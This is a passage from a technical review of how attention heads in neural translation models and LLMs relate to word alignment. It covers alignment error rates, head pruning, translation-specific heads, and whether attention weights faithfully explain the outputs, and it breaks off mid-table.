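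Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, therefore assigned the weights to the input word. In other words, they read the alignment of each word one step later, when the decoder already has that word. Luong and colleagues had used the same convention for some of their recurrent systems. For German–English, the two ways of reading the weights give these error rates:

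| Decoder layer | AER, weights assigned to output word (Garg and colleagues) | AER, weights assigned to input word (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 80.5% |
| 6 | 56.3% | 81.5% |

The columns come from different models, so only the general pattern is comparable. The layers that seemed to have no alignment are the most accurate when read one step later. This also explains why averaging over layers works badly, since the average mixes weights that belong to two different words. Reading the average one step later doesn't help, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments it made the German–English AER worse.

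Garg and colleagues needed human alignments to find the best layer. Chen and colleagues avoided this by training one model for each translation direction and choosing the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best. On German–English, this method selected the third layer in both models, which was also the best choice when measured against human alignments.

They also trained small networks to recover words from the decoder states. The networks recovered the input word more than 98% of the time in every layer, but the output word at most 83.5% of the time. This supports their choice, since a decoder state represents the input word more reliably than the word the system has yet to produce.

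A decoder may attend to the source of a word it has already produced because it needs to keep track of what it has translated, which is the purpose of input feeding in recurrent systems. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

### Training one head to align

Garg and colleagues then trained one head in the fifth layer for alignment, with the same kind of alignment term that Liu and colleagues had used for recurrent systems. The other heads were still free to attend elsewhere.

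Garg and colleagues got the alignments for this training from the model itself, by merging the fifth-layer averages of an ordinary transformer in both directions. In their larger experiment, the merged alignments included only 29.6% of the correct links, but 94.2% of the links they included were correct, so a few reliable links were apparently enough to train the head.

Training the head lowered AER on German–English from 32.6% to 25.4%, and giving it the whole target sentence lowered AER to 20.2%. This required running the decoder twice, once with later words masked to train translation and once without the mask to train alignment. When trained on alignments from GIZA++, the head reached 16.0%, better than the 18.9% of GIZA++. In one sentence, it linked "them" to *Voraussetzungen* ("criteria"), which GIZA++ had failed to do.

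Alignment training hardly changed translation quality. In the larger system, from German to English, BLEU was 33.1 without it and between 33.1 and 33.2 with it, although AER fell from 66.8% to as low as 17.5%. The trained head therefore provides a good alignment that the model may not need. Perhaps the other heads already supplied the same information, or the later layers made little use of the trained head. Removing that head would help distinguish these explanations, but Garg and colleagues don't report doing so.

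### Saliency

Ding and colleagues took a different approach that doesn't rely on attention weights. Their saliency score measures how strongly the probability of an output word depends on the embedding of a source word:

saliency(xᵢ, yₜ) = Σₖ eᵢ,ₖ × ∂p(yₜ) / ∂eᵢ,ₖ

Here eᵢ,ₖ is the k-th number in the embedding of source word xᵢ. The derivative is the rate at which the probability of yₜ changes as that number changes. For an embedding of (2, −1) and derivatives of 0.10 and 0.05, the saliency is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. yₜ is aligned to the source word with the highest saliency.

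This score depends on the output word, so "often" and "travels" can have different alignments even at the same step. It can also be negative. In one sentence, the German *nur* ("only") had a strongly negative score for "should", meaning it made "should" less likely. An earlier saliency measure, which used absolute values, gave *nur* a high score for "should".

The formula worked very badly when applied directly to the transformer, with an AER of 77.7% from German to English. The probability can change sharply with tiny changes in the embeddings, so the derivative at a single point is unreliable. Ding and colleagues therefore added random noise to the embeddings, computed the scores for 30 noisy copies and averaged them, a technique called SmoothGrad. AER fell to 36.4%, compared with 53.4% for the attention weights. They tuned the noise on 30 of the test sentences, which may slightly favour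 their method.

Much of the improvement came from comparing saliency with the wrong layer. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with better choices of layer and obtained these error rates, after merging the alignments from both directions:

| Method | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention averaged over all layers | 39.8% | 21.2% | 32.7% |
| Attention in the fifth layer | 28.1% | 16.0% | 30.9% |
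| Saliency (Ding and colleagues) | 29.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% |
| One trained head, whole target sentence (Garg and colleagues) | 20.2% | 7.7% | 26.0% |
| Attention read one step later, best layer | 17.9% | 6.6% | 23.9% |
| fast-align | 25.7% | 12.1% | 31.8% |
| GIZA++ | 17.8% | 6.1% | 26.0% |

Saliency is about as accurate as the fifth layer's attention but takes far more computation. Reading attention one step later is much more accurate than either and roughly matches GIZA++ without further training. Chen and colleagues also trained a small extra alignment module on the resulting alignments, leaving the translation model unchanged. Its error rates were 15.4%, 4.7% and 21.2%, all lower than GIZA++'s.

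Alignments like these have practical uses even if the model doesn't depend on them. Chen and colleagues used them to decide where to insert dictionary translations in the output. For German-to-English translation, BLEU was 32.3 without a dictionary, 33.7 when they chose the place using the fifth layer's attention, and 34.3 when they read attention one step later.

Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment to judge saliency methods, because human alignments are themselves ambiguous.

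### Large weights on short vectors

Attention weights describe only part of what an attention head computes. Each head first transforms every source vector x into a new vector f(x), using its value matrix and an output matrix. It then adds these vectors up in proportion to the weights:

output = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

A source token's contribution therefore depends on both its attention weight αⱼ and the length of its transformed vector f(xⱼ). Kobayashi and colleagues measure this contribution as the length, or norm, of αⱼf(xⱼ).

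Suppose a head has the following weights and vectors for *ein Schüler* and the marker that ends the sentence:

| Source token | Weight α | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Length of αf(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ein* | 0.10 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.20 |
| *Schüler* | 0.20 | (3, 4) | 5 | 1.00 |
| End marker | 0.70 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The output is (0.84, 0.86). Leaving out the end marker, which has 70% of the weight, changes the output only to (0.80, 0.80), while leaving out *Schüler* changes it to (0.24, 0.06). Using the weights alone would align the output word with the end marker, but using the lengths correctly aligns it with *Schüler*.

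Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in a German–English transformer. The end marker often received a heavy weight, but its transformed vector was short. They compared weights with vector lengths, averaging the results of five training runs:

| Best layer | AER, weights only | AER, weights and vector lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to output word | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| Assigned to input word | 29.8% | 25.0% |

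Including vector lengths lowered AER by 5 to 6 points, and assigning the weights to the input word lowered it by 16 to 18 points. The apparent misalignment therefore came more from reading attention at the wrong step than from ignoring vector lengths.

Vector length also helps find the right layer without human alignments. The layer with the longest weighted vectors on average was the best one for aligning the input word, with an AER of 25.0%. Choosing a single head this way was less reliable. The chosen head had an AER of 23.6% to 25.7% in four training runs, but 77.5% in the fifth.

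A long vector is better evidence that a token affects the translation than a large attention weight is, but it isn't conclusive. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out. Later layers may also not use the part of the output that a vector changes.

The same analysis helps explain why punctuation attracts so much attention. Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words rather than to translate. Its attention weights were large for full stops, commas and the separators between text passages, but the vectors of these tokens were mostly short. For the separators, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69. Encoder state vectors in recurrent systems can also differ in length, so the share of attention that Ghader and Monz found on punctuation may overstate its contribution.

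### Specialized heads and pruning

Heads in the encoder attend from source words to other source words, so they can't align the source with the translation. But they were among the first heads that researchers tested by removal. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the 48 encoder heads of transformers that translate from English into Russian, German and French. They first estimated how much each head contributed to the predictions, then looked for patterns in the weights of the most important ones. They found three types:

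- positional heads, which give their largest weight to the previous word or the next word at least 90% of the time;
- syntactic heads, which connect words in a dependency relation, such as a verb and its object;
- a head in the first layer that attends to the rarest words of the sentence.

Many related words are neighbours, so a head could seem syntactic because it attends to the next word. Voita and colleagues therefore compared each head with a baseline that always chooses the word at the most common distance for the relation. In the English–Russian model trained on news and similar text, the best head connected verbs to their objects 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. For verbs and their subjects, the figures were 45% and 35%. For nouns and the adjectives that modify them, they were 74% and 72%, so the best head for this relation might just be attending to the neighbouring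 word.

Voita and colleagues tested which heads the model could do without by multiplying each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. They continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates, so that the gates of unhelpful heads closed completely. With 10 of its 48 heads left, the English–Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU. A model for film subtitles stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model with four heads. Pruning removed the positional and syntactic heads last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads still had heads of every type.

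These results show that a transformer can translate well with few encoder heads, but not that the original model used only those few. Training continued during pruning, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed heads had done. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder fixed, however, so it could not learn to compensate for the removed heads.

Surplus heads also make attention weights harder to interpret, because a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is useful. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that heads that don't focus on the relevant token focus on irrelevant ones, and that most of the surplus heads can be removed without a significant loss of performance. An average over heads would include this irrelevant attention.

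### One attention distribution for prompt, source and output

In a decoder-only language model, each head divides its attention weight among the instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far. To find alignments, a researcher therefore has to locate the source in the prompt and compare only the weights on it.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses attention weights to align words in a system that translates English speech while the speaker is still talking. One model transcribes the speech, and Gemma 4, Google's language model, drafts a translation of the transcript so far. For each drafted word, the system finds the source word with the largest attention weight. If the speaker has not yet reached that word, the system discards the rest of the draft and waits. A one-word margin allows for small errors.

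Following *Token Alignment Heads* (2026), which found that only a small number of heads in multilingual language models track word alignment, they scored all 336 heads. The score is the percentage of aligned output tokens for which the largest attention weight falls on the correct source token. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, supplied the alignments for selecting the heads. Fuxa and Macháček kept the best eight for each language pair and compared them with all 336 together:

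| Translation from English into | Best 8 heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |
| Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |

Even in the selected heads, source words received an average of only 17% of the attention weight on 78 test prompts. Other parts of the prompt, including the instructions and the translation that the system had already accepted, received 81%, and the new draft received 2%. A head can therefore align words very accurately even when less than a fifth of its attention goes to the source.

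The more accurate alignments had little effect on the finished system, so a good average over all heads was nearly sufficient for deciding when to wait. With eight heads, the English–German system scored 0.879 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, with an average delay of 1.96 seconds, excluding computing time. With all heads, it scored 0.885, with a delay of 2.06 seconds.

These experiments only concern extraction, not whether Gemma needs the eight alignment heads. Fuxa and Macháček changed which heads the waiting rule uses, but Gemma always ran with all its heads. *Token Alignment Heads* tested whether models need such heads by disabling them, and Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, describe the results as showing that the heads are important.

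### Finding heads by replacing their output

Another approach is to start with the model's behaviour and look for the heads that influence it. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted Meta's language model LLaMA 2 to translate single words, such as "cloud" from English into Chinese. They also prepared prompts with the same form but no translation task, for example by replacing the name of the target language with "Nothing".

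They then ran the model on a translation prompt but replaced one head's output with its output for the other prompt. If the score of the correct translation changed by more than 1%, they counted the head as crucial. Fewer than 5% of heads were crucial, and most of these were in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. More than 60% of the crucial heads were the same for language pairs that shared a source or target language, and more than 70% for the two directions of a pair.

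To find out what these heads attend to, Zhang and colleagues examined attention weights together with value vectors, based on Kobayashi and colleagues' results. They distinguish source, indicator and positional heads. Source heads attend to the word to be translated, indicator heads attend to language names and punctuation such as the colon, and positional heads mostly attend to neighbouring tokens.

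Replacing the outputs of an increasing number of crucial heads with averages from the prompts without a translation task sharply reduced accuracy from English to Chinese. Doing the same to random heads changed accuracy by no more than about 2%. The model therefore needs at least some of the crucial heads to translate words. Fine-tuning only 64 of the heads improved translation about as much as fine-tuning the whole model.

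But translating single words provides little evidence about alignment. When the prompt has only one word to translate, a source head doesn't have to select between *wollen* and *gehen*. Showing that a source head aligns words would require checking whether it attends to the right source word at each step of translating a full sentence.

The choice of comparison prompt also affects which heads the method finds. Replacing the language name with "Nothing" changes the information about the target language but keeps the source word, so the method should mostly find heads that respond to the instruction. Lasnier and colleagues' results support this. In the same model, they found that four of Zhang and colleagues' five most important heads for English–Chinese affect the choice of language, while the most important one had almost no effect.

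### Separate heads for language and meaning

Lasnier and colleagues studied whole sentences, translating between English and ten other languages in both directions, which makes 20 directions. They used models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each prompt contained five example translations followed by a new sentence, without any instructions. They then spoiled the examples in two ways:

- To find heads that identify the target language, they kept the meaning of the example translations but put them into a mixture of other languages.
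- To find heads that preserve meaning, they kept the language but replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences.

For each head, they ran the model on the spoiled prompt, inserted the head's average output from the good prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct next token:

Δ = log p(correct token, with the head's output replaced) − log p(correct token)

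If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20, for example, Δ is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Because a sentence has many tokens, Δ was measured at the one where the predictions from the good and spoiled prompts differed most.

Only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, had a large effect, and they were mostly the same in all 20 directions. The heads for language and the heads for meaning were largely different. Among the top 5% of each type, the overlap was 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no heads in common) to 1 (identical sets).

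Lasnier and colleagues next tested whether these heads are enough to make a model translate. They gave Gemma 3 a sentence with no examples, instructions or language names, and steered the model by adding the average outputs of the top 1% of language heads and the top 1% of meaning heads at every step. The translations were about as good as those from ordinary translation prompts. Steering with only one type of head worked much worse.

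They also set the outputs of the heads to zero while giving the model normal instructions. The effect depended on the direction:

| Heads removed | Translation from English | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | quality collapses; output mixes several languages | quality declines gradually; output stays in English |
| Meaning heads | quality declines gradually; source text often repeated | quality drops sharply; output stays in English |

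Removing just 1% of these heads did substantial damage, much more than removing the same number of random heads. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference between the translation directions to the large amount of English in the training data. English is the model's default, so it needs the language heads mainly to produce other languages.

Together, the steering and removal experiments are strong evidence that these heads matter for translation, but the heads probably don't align words. A steering vector is an average over many sentences and is the same at every step, so it can't indicate that the next word should come from *wollen* rather than *gehen*. That information must come from the rest of the model. The meaning vectors from one language pair also worked for most others, which would be surprising if they contained information about particular words or word order. In a small Qwen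 model, the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found did not overlap with those that *Token Alignment Heads* had identified.

Heads that matter for translation may also matter for other tasks. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) tested two language models and likewise found that heads relevant to translation were largely the same across language pairs, though Hebrew and Hindi differed more from the rest. Disabling the ten heads that most helped translation weakened the models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in all eight languages tested. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes heads that connect the model's internal, language-independent representation to output in the target language. Without these heads, performance on multilingual reasoning tasks collapsed. So if translation quality drops when a head is disabled, that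 doesn't show that the head is specific to translation, let alone to alignment.

### Heads that attend without being needed

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, September 2026) makes the most direct comparison of what a head attends to and what the model needs. It studies words whose translation depends on earlier sentences. English "it", for example, becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. The test gives the model one correct translation and others with a wrong word, and counts how often the correct one is the most probable.

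For a head and a pair of words, such as a pronoun and its noun, they distinguish three properties:

- The head attends to the link if its average weight on it is high.
- The link is necessary if accuracy falls when they set the weight to 0.01.
- The link is beneficial if accuracy rises when they set the weight to 0.99.

Testing every head with every link would take thousands of runs even for a small model, so Maka and colleagues used gradients to estimate which changes would help and usually tested only the most promising 3%. This let them cover 50 combinations of model, language and type of ambiguity, across four models and translation from English into four languages.

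Some heads improved accuracy. In EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, strengthening one link between the German and English pronouns raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.7%. Certain heads helped with several kinds of links and in several languages, but a high average weight did not reliably identify them.

One head in layer 14 of EuroLLM put a lot of weight on the position of the English pronoun when the model was about to produce the German one. By the usual standard, this head aligns the two pronouns, at least to within one word. But when Maka and colleagues varied the weight from 0.01 to 0.99, the model's accuracy in choosing the correct pronoun stayed within the margin of error.

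The choice of test partly explains this result. English "it" doesn't reveal the gender of the noun, so a link to "it" can't help much in choosing between *er*, *sie* and *es*. The link might still affect whether the model produces a pronoun at that point in the sentence, which this test doesn't measure.

This objection doesn't apply to a second head, in layer 24, which attended to the earlier word that resolved the ambiguity. Changing its weight also made no significant difference. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads provide the same information, so the model can do without any one of them. If so, many heads will look unnecessary when changed one at a time, and only removing a whole group can show whether the model depends on the link.

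## Whether attention weights explain what the model outputs

An attention head can give a large weight to a link that the output doesn't depend on, as Maka and colleagues found with German pronouns. The largest weight may therefore not be the reason for an output word, though researchers often treat it that way when they plot attention weights as a heatmap, a grid of source and output words in which stronger colours mark larger weights.

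### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it matches what people would expect, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. If an attention heatmap links "accessible" to German *verfügbar*, the explanation is plausible because a translator would make the same link. But it isn't faithful if the network relied mainly on the English words it had already produced.

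Alignment error rate (AER) measures plausibility, because it uses human alignments as the standard. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, reject AER as a test of faithfulness, following the criteria for such tests that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in 2020. A faithful explanation should identify the cause of a mistranslation too, even where a human annotator would link a different word. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of declaring a model faithful or unfaithful.

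### The dispute over text classification

The dispute began with text classifiers, such as networks that label a film review as positive or negative. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that a classifier can give the same output with very different attention weights, and took this as a reason not to trust heatmaps. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) quotes their conclusion that the weights "largely do not" meaningfully explain predictions. Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), calling the weights "only noisy predictors" of importance.

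Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to Moradi and colleagues, they objected that attention may contribute little to some classification tasks, in which case changing it proves little, and that it is too easy to change the weights for one input at a time after training. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to classify well with weights far from the original ones. These models were less accurate, so the original weights could not be freely replaced.

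Translation differs from classification in ways that affect both sides of this argument. Attention clearly matters for translation, since it greatly improved the early recurrent systems. A translation system also chooses each word from perhaps 50,000, while a classifier chooses from a few labels. If the attention weights are changed, a classifier with two labels can easily give the same label by chance, but a translation system is much less likely to produce the same word that way. However, replacing "begin" with "start" counts as a changed output even though the meaning is the same.

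The most important difference is that the decoder can use the words it has already produced, called the target prefix. After "ladies and", it can predict "gentlemen" with little information from the source sentence. Attention may therefore explain some words in a translation but not others.

### Same word, different weights

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted Jain and Wallace's test to a recurrent German–English system. After the system had translated a sentence, they went through the output word by word, changed the attention weights for that step alone, and checked whether the system still chose the same word. They used three kinds of counterfactual weights, meaning weights that suggest a different explanation from the original ones:

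- They shuffled the weights at random, making sure that the largest one moved to another source word.
- They gave every source word the same weight.
- They removed the largest weight and let the softmax divide the attention among the other words.

Four further changes measured how sensitive the system is to its weights. The results cover 139,465 output tokens, of which 68% were function words such as "the" and "is" and 32% were content words:

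| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 33% | 6% |
| Equal weights | 53% | 11% |
| No weight on the most attended word | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| All weights zero | 9% | 0% |
| Attention only to the last encoder state | 20% | 2% |
| Attention only to the most attended word | 71% | 83% |
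| Original largest weight, equal weights elsewhere | 86% | 86% |

About 53% of all output tokens stayed the same under at least one of the three kinds of counterfactual weights. This is a lower bound, because other weights might preserve more tokens. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention alone can't reliably explain the system's choices.

They explain the gap between function and content words by arguing that the target prefix largely determines function words. Many of the content words that stayed the same most often also belong to common English expressions. "Bit" stayed the same in 88% of cases, "course" in 87% and "states" in 73%, presumably often in "a little bit", "of course" and "united states".

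The result for zero weights is harder to interpret. The only words that stayed the same were commas, which Moradi and colleagues attribute to the decoder's strength as a language model. But these made up 9% of the function words, or about 8,500 tokens, and the whole output had only 8,582 commas, so nearly every comma stayed the same. A decoder that always produced a comma when it received nothing from the source would give the same result.

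The last two rows of the table are relevant to Ghader and Monz's view that attention outside the word alignment carries useful information. When the system kept its largest weight and divided the rest evenly, 86% of the words stayed the same, so the exact distribution of the smaller weights rarely determined the output. But Ghader and Monz's claim was about verbs, which Moradi and colleagues don't report separately in this test.

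### What an unchanged word shows

Moradi and colleagues assume that a decision shouldn't have several contradictory justifications, but the two attention heatmaps in their example may only appear contradictory. Their system translated *und wir wollen dieses material für alle verfügbar machen* ("and we want to make this material accessible to everyone"). It produced "accessible" with most of the weight on *verfügbar*, and still produced it after they moved the weight to *alle* ("everyone"). Because the encoder was bidirectional and *alle* stands directly before *verfügbar*, the state for *alle* may contain much of the same information as the state for *verfügbar*. The decoder could therefore have used *verfügbar* both times.

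Source information can also reach the output through the decoder state, which depends on the context vector from the previous step. Moradi and colleagues left that vector unchanged, so the decoder state could already have contained the source information needed to predict a word before they altered the weights for it. Their test therefore measures whether the weights at one step are necessary when attention at all earlier steps is normal.

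The output word can also stay the same when its probability drops sharply. If the probability of "accessible" falls from 0.95 to 0.40 and no other word exceeds 0.40, the test counts the word as unchanged, although attention clearly affected the prediction. An unchanged word therefore shows that the system didn't need its largest weight where it was to produce that word, but it doesn't prove that the original weights played no role.

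### A faithfulness score and training to raise it

In their 2021 paper, Moradi and colleagues turned these tests into a score:

faithfulness = number of output tokens that change in the tests / number of output tokens

A token counts toward the combined score only if it changes in all three tests. The new shuffling test tries several random orders until the token changes, which gives the system more chances to pass. The tested systems were again recurrent, with a single set of attention weights. The researchers avoided transformers because their attention heads may differ in faithfulness. They expected larger models to score worse, since a stronger decoder can guess more words from the prefix.

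They then trained the systems to score higher. The score itself counts changed words, so it can't guide training, which needs a quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters. They therefore added the log probability of the system's original word ŷ under the counterfactual weights α′:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ log p(ŷ | x, α′)

The first term rewards correct translations, and the second rewards a low probability for the original word when the weights are wrong. If that probability falls from 0.60 to 0.10, for example, the log probability falls from −0.51 to −2.30. They capped the reward at a log probability of −2.5, or a probability of about 0.08, because the original word needn't become any less likely than that. Training with both terms from the start worked poorly, so they first trained each system normally and then added the second term.

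| Language pair and training | Content words, combined score | Function words, combined score | BLEU, average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, normal | 76% | 32% | 24.85 |
| German–English, with faithfulness term | 89% | 86% | 25.21 |
| Czech–English, normal | 78% | 33% | 19.68 |
| Czech–English, with faithfulness term | 89% | 82% | 20.40 |

Moradi and colleagues suggest that translation improved because the decoder relied less on the words it had already generated. One German sentence contained *es ist alles hier* ("it's all here"). The normal system produced "it 's all right", a common English phrase, and changing the attention weights didn't affect that output. The retrained system produced "it 's all here".

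More concentrated attention did not have this effect. A separate German–English system, trained to concentrate its weights, had an average attention entropy of 0.43, compared with 0.89 for the normal system, but its combined scores were practically the same as the normal system's (76% and 33%). The system with the faithfulness term had an entropy of 1.0, slightly higher than the normal system's. A heatmap with one dark cell per row is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful.

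The higher scores may partly reflect training for the test. Equal weights always produce a plain average of the encoder states, and a decoder could learn to recognize this average and produce some other word. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in Czech–English, training only with shuffled weights raised the share of function words that changed under equal weights from 48% to 97%. However, the training produces a new system whose output depends more on attention, and doesn't make the original system's heatmaps more faithful.

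The paper also breaks the scores down by part of speech. These are the German–English figures:

| Part of speech | Normal training | With faithfulness term |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 84% | 86% |
| Adjective | 68% | 87% |
| Adverb | 66% | 80% |
| Noun | 63% | 87% |
| Verb | 47% | 80% |
| Pronoun | 42% | 78% |
| Determiner | 35% | 74% |
| Adposition | 30% | 75% |
| Punctuation | 19% | 70% |
| Particle | 13% | 63% |

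Under normal training, verbs depended less on the attention weights than nouns did. This fits the suspicion that verbs were easy for Ghader and Monz's system to predict because so many of them are auxiliaries. In the 2019 experiment, the model still produced "be" in 91% of cases and "is" in 88% after its attention weights were changed. But none of the three tests removes attention only from a verb's subject or object, so it remains unclear whether those words help the model predict the verb.

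### Attention to the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, argue that a transformer's cross-attention aligns words badly but still largely explains its predictions. They trained a German–English transformer and compared its attention with 508 human-aligned sentence pairs that many earlier studies had also used. In the best layer, 60.6% of the alignment errors came from output words whose largest weight fell on the source sentence's final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence marker after it.

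Kobayashi and colleagues had already noticed the marker's short vectors, and here its value vector had a length of almost zero in every head. This matters because a transformer adds the output of cross-attention to the vector that the decoder already has, which contains information about the prefix. Suppose the decoder's vector is (2, 1), the value vector of a source word is (3, 4) and that of the end marker is (0, 0):

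| Weight on source word | Weight on end marker | Added by cross-attention | New decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (2.7, 3.6) | (4.7, 4.6) |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.3, 0.4) | (2.3, 1.4) |

In the second row, the decoder's vector hardly changes, so the next word depends mostly on the prefix. The attention weights always sum to 1, so the network can't attend to nothing, but attending to an empty end-of-sentence token has the same effect. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model five times, and in one run attending to the final punctuation mark had this effect instead.

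A large weight on the end marker is therefore wrong as an alignment but informative about the computation, because it means that little is coming from the source. To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured how much each output word depends on the source and on the prefix. They added a little random noise to the source embeddings, left the prefix alone, and computed the variance of the output word's probability over N noisy copies:

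source contribution = (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

Here pₙ is the probability for copy n and p̄ is the average. They then did the same with noise in the prefix. If two noisy sources give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the source contribution is 0.01. If two noisy prefixes give 0.3 and 0.9, the prefix contribution is 0.09, so the word depends more on the prefix.

Their main example begins *Herr Kommissar, liebe kolleginnen und kollegen!*, where the human translation has "ladies and gentlemen". The prefix contributed heavily to "gentlemen", with "ladies" contributing the most. Similarly, "by" depended on "begin" and "for" on "thanking". All of these words had large attention weights on the end of the source sentence. The system split the name *Burtone* into three pieces. The first came almost entirely from the source, while the later ones also depended on the pieces before them.

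Across the test set, 49.1% of adpositions had more than half of their attention on the end of the sentence, compared with 24% of nouns, 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numbers. Ferrando and Costa-jussà attribute this to function words depending more on their context. The figures only partly support that explanation, because determiners (9.4%) and auxiliaries (4.5%) are also function words but had lower figures than nouns and verbs. The high figure for nouns may come from words like *Burtone*, since the last piece of a split word often attended to the end of the sentence.

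The title's claim that attention weights "largely explain" the predictions goes further than this evidence. The detailed comparison of attention with source and prefix contributions covers one example sentence, and the figures for the whole test set show only which parts of speech attend to the end. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also did not move the weight from the end marker to *kollegen* to see whether "gentlemen" would change. The weights are also not enough to explain the output, because a reader has to know that the end marker's value vector is nearly empty, and the cross-attention heatmap doesn't show which prefix word had the most influence.

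In this analysis, Ferrando and Costa-jussà assigned the attention weights to the output word, even though assigning them to the decoder's input word gives a lower alignment error rate (AER). The system has already produced that input word, so aligning it accurately doesn't explain the next word.

### Measuring the source against the prefix

Ferrando, Costa-jussà and three colleagues then developed ALTI+, a method that estimates how much each source and prefix token influences a prediction. It estimates how much each vector in a layer draws on the vectors below it, and combines these shares across layers. If an output vector takes 60% of its content from one vector, and that vector takes 50% from a source token, the token contributes 30% through this path. Adding up all the paths from the source and from the prefix gives the total influence of each.

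*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applies the method to a bilingual and a multilingual transformer. The end marker again helped the models avoid taking in source information. The source contributed nothing when the models hallucinated, producing fluent text unrelated to it. It also contributed little when they translated from English into a language with little training data.

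Cross-attention weights alone can't show that a model is ignoring the source, because they sum to 1 however much the source contributes. Comparing the source's contribution with that of the target prefix therefore helps find errors. In 2023, Dale and colleagues used ALTI+ scores to detect hallucinated translations.

### Evidence from speech and large language models

In speech systems, cross-attention connects output words to moments in a recording. Engineers use it to timestamp words and decide when a live translation system should wait for more speech. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested whether the weights identify the parts of the audio that matter. Their models had between 125 and 878 million parameters. The smallest only transcribed English, while the others transcribed and translated English and Italian.

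One study masked different parts of the audio and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed for each output token. It then compared the resulting map of important moments with the cross-attention weights. Averaging the weights over heads and layers gave the best match, but attention still captured only about 50% of the importance of the input.

One possible reason is that the encoder mixes information across time, so a vector for one moment also contains information about others. To allow for this, Papi and colleagues set encoder states to zero instead of masking the audio. Cross-attention then captured 52% to 75% of the importance at best. Mixing in the encoder therefore explains part of the gap, but even the weights' account of which encoder states the decoder uses is incomplete.

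The summary "half explanation" is easy to take too literally. Papi and colleagues compared the maps by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a correlation of 0.5 doesn't mean that attention accounts for half of the computation. The map they compared attention with is also an estimate, which depends on how they masked the input.

Decoder-only language models give a similarly mixed result. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested Llama and Mistral models on text classification and open-ended writing, though not on translation. They compared raw attention from the last layer with random scores in two ways:

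- For sufficiency, they kept mostly the highly scored tokens and measured how much of the original prediction survived.
- For comprehensiveness, they removed mostly those tokens and measured how much the prediction changed.

Every method had to keep the same expected number of tokens, because methods that give high scores to many words otherwise gain an unfair advantage. Attention did better than random scores on sufficiency, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 for one model and 0.461 against 0.365 for the other. The two were almost equal on comprehensiveness (0.768 against 0.779 for the first model, and 0.507 against 0.499 for the second). The words that attention scored highly therefore helped to preserve the prediction, but removing them did about as much damage as removing words at random. This would happen if other words in the prompt carry the same information.

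### Giving attention maps to a student model

Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps someone else predict the model's output. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, used a second translation model, the student, in place of a person. They applied eight methods for estimating how much each source token influences each target token to a trained teacher model. They inserted the resulting maps into the attention of the untrained student, which learned from 220,000 sentence pairs.

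The maps always linked source tokens to target tokens, but the researchers inserted them in two different places. One was the encoder's self-attention, which normally connects source tokens only with each other. The other was cross-attention, where such maps would seem to belong. These BLEU scores are for translation into English, with the student's attention scores multiplied by the maps:

| Map and place | From German | From French | From Arabic |
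|---|---|---|---|
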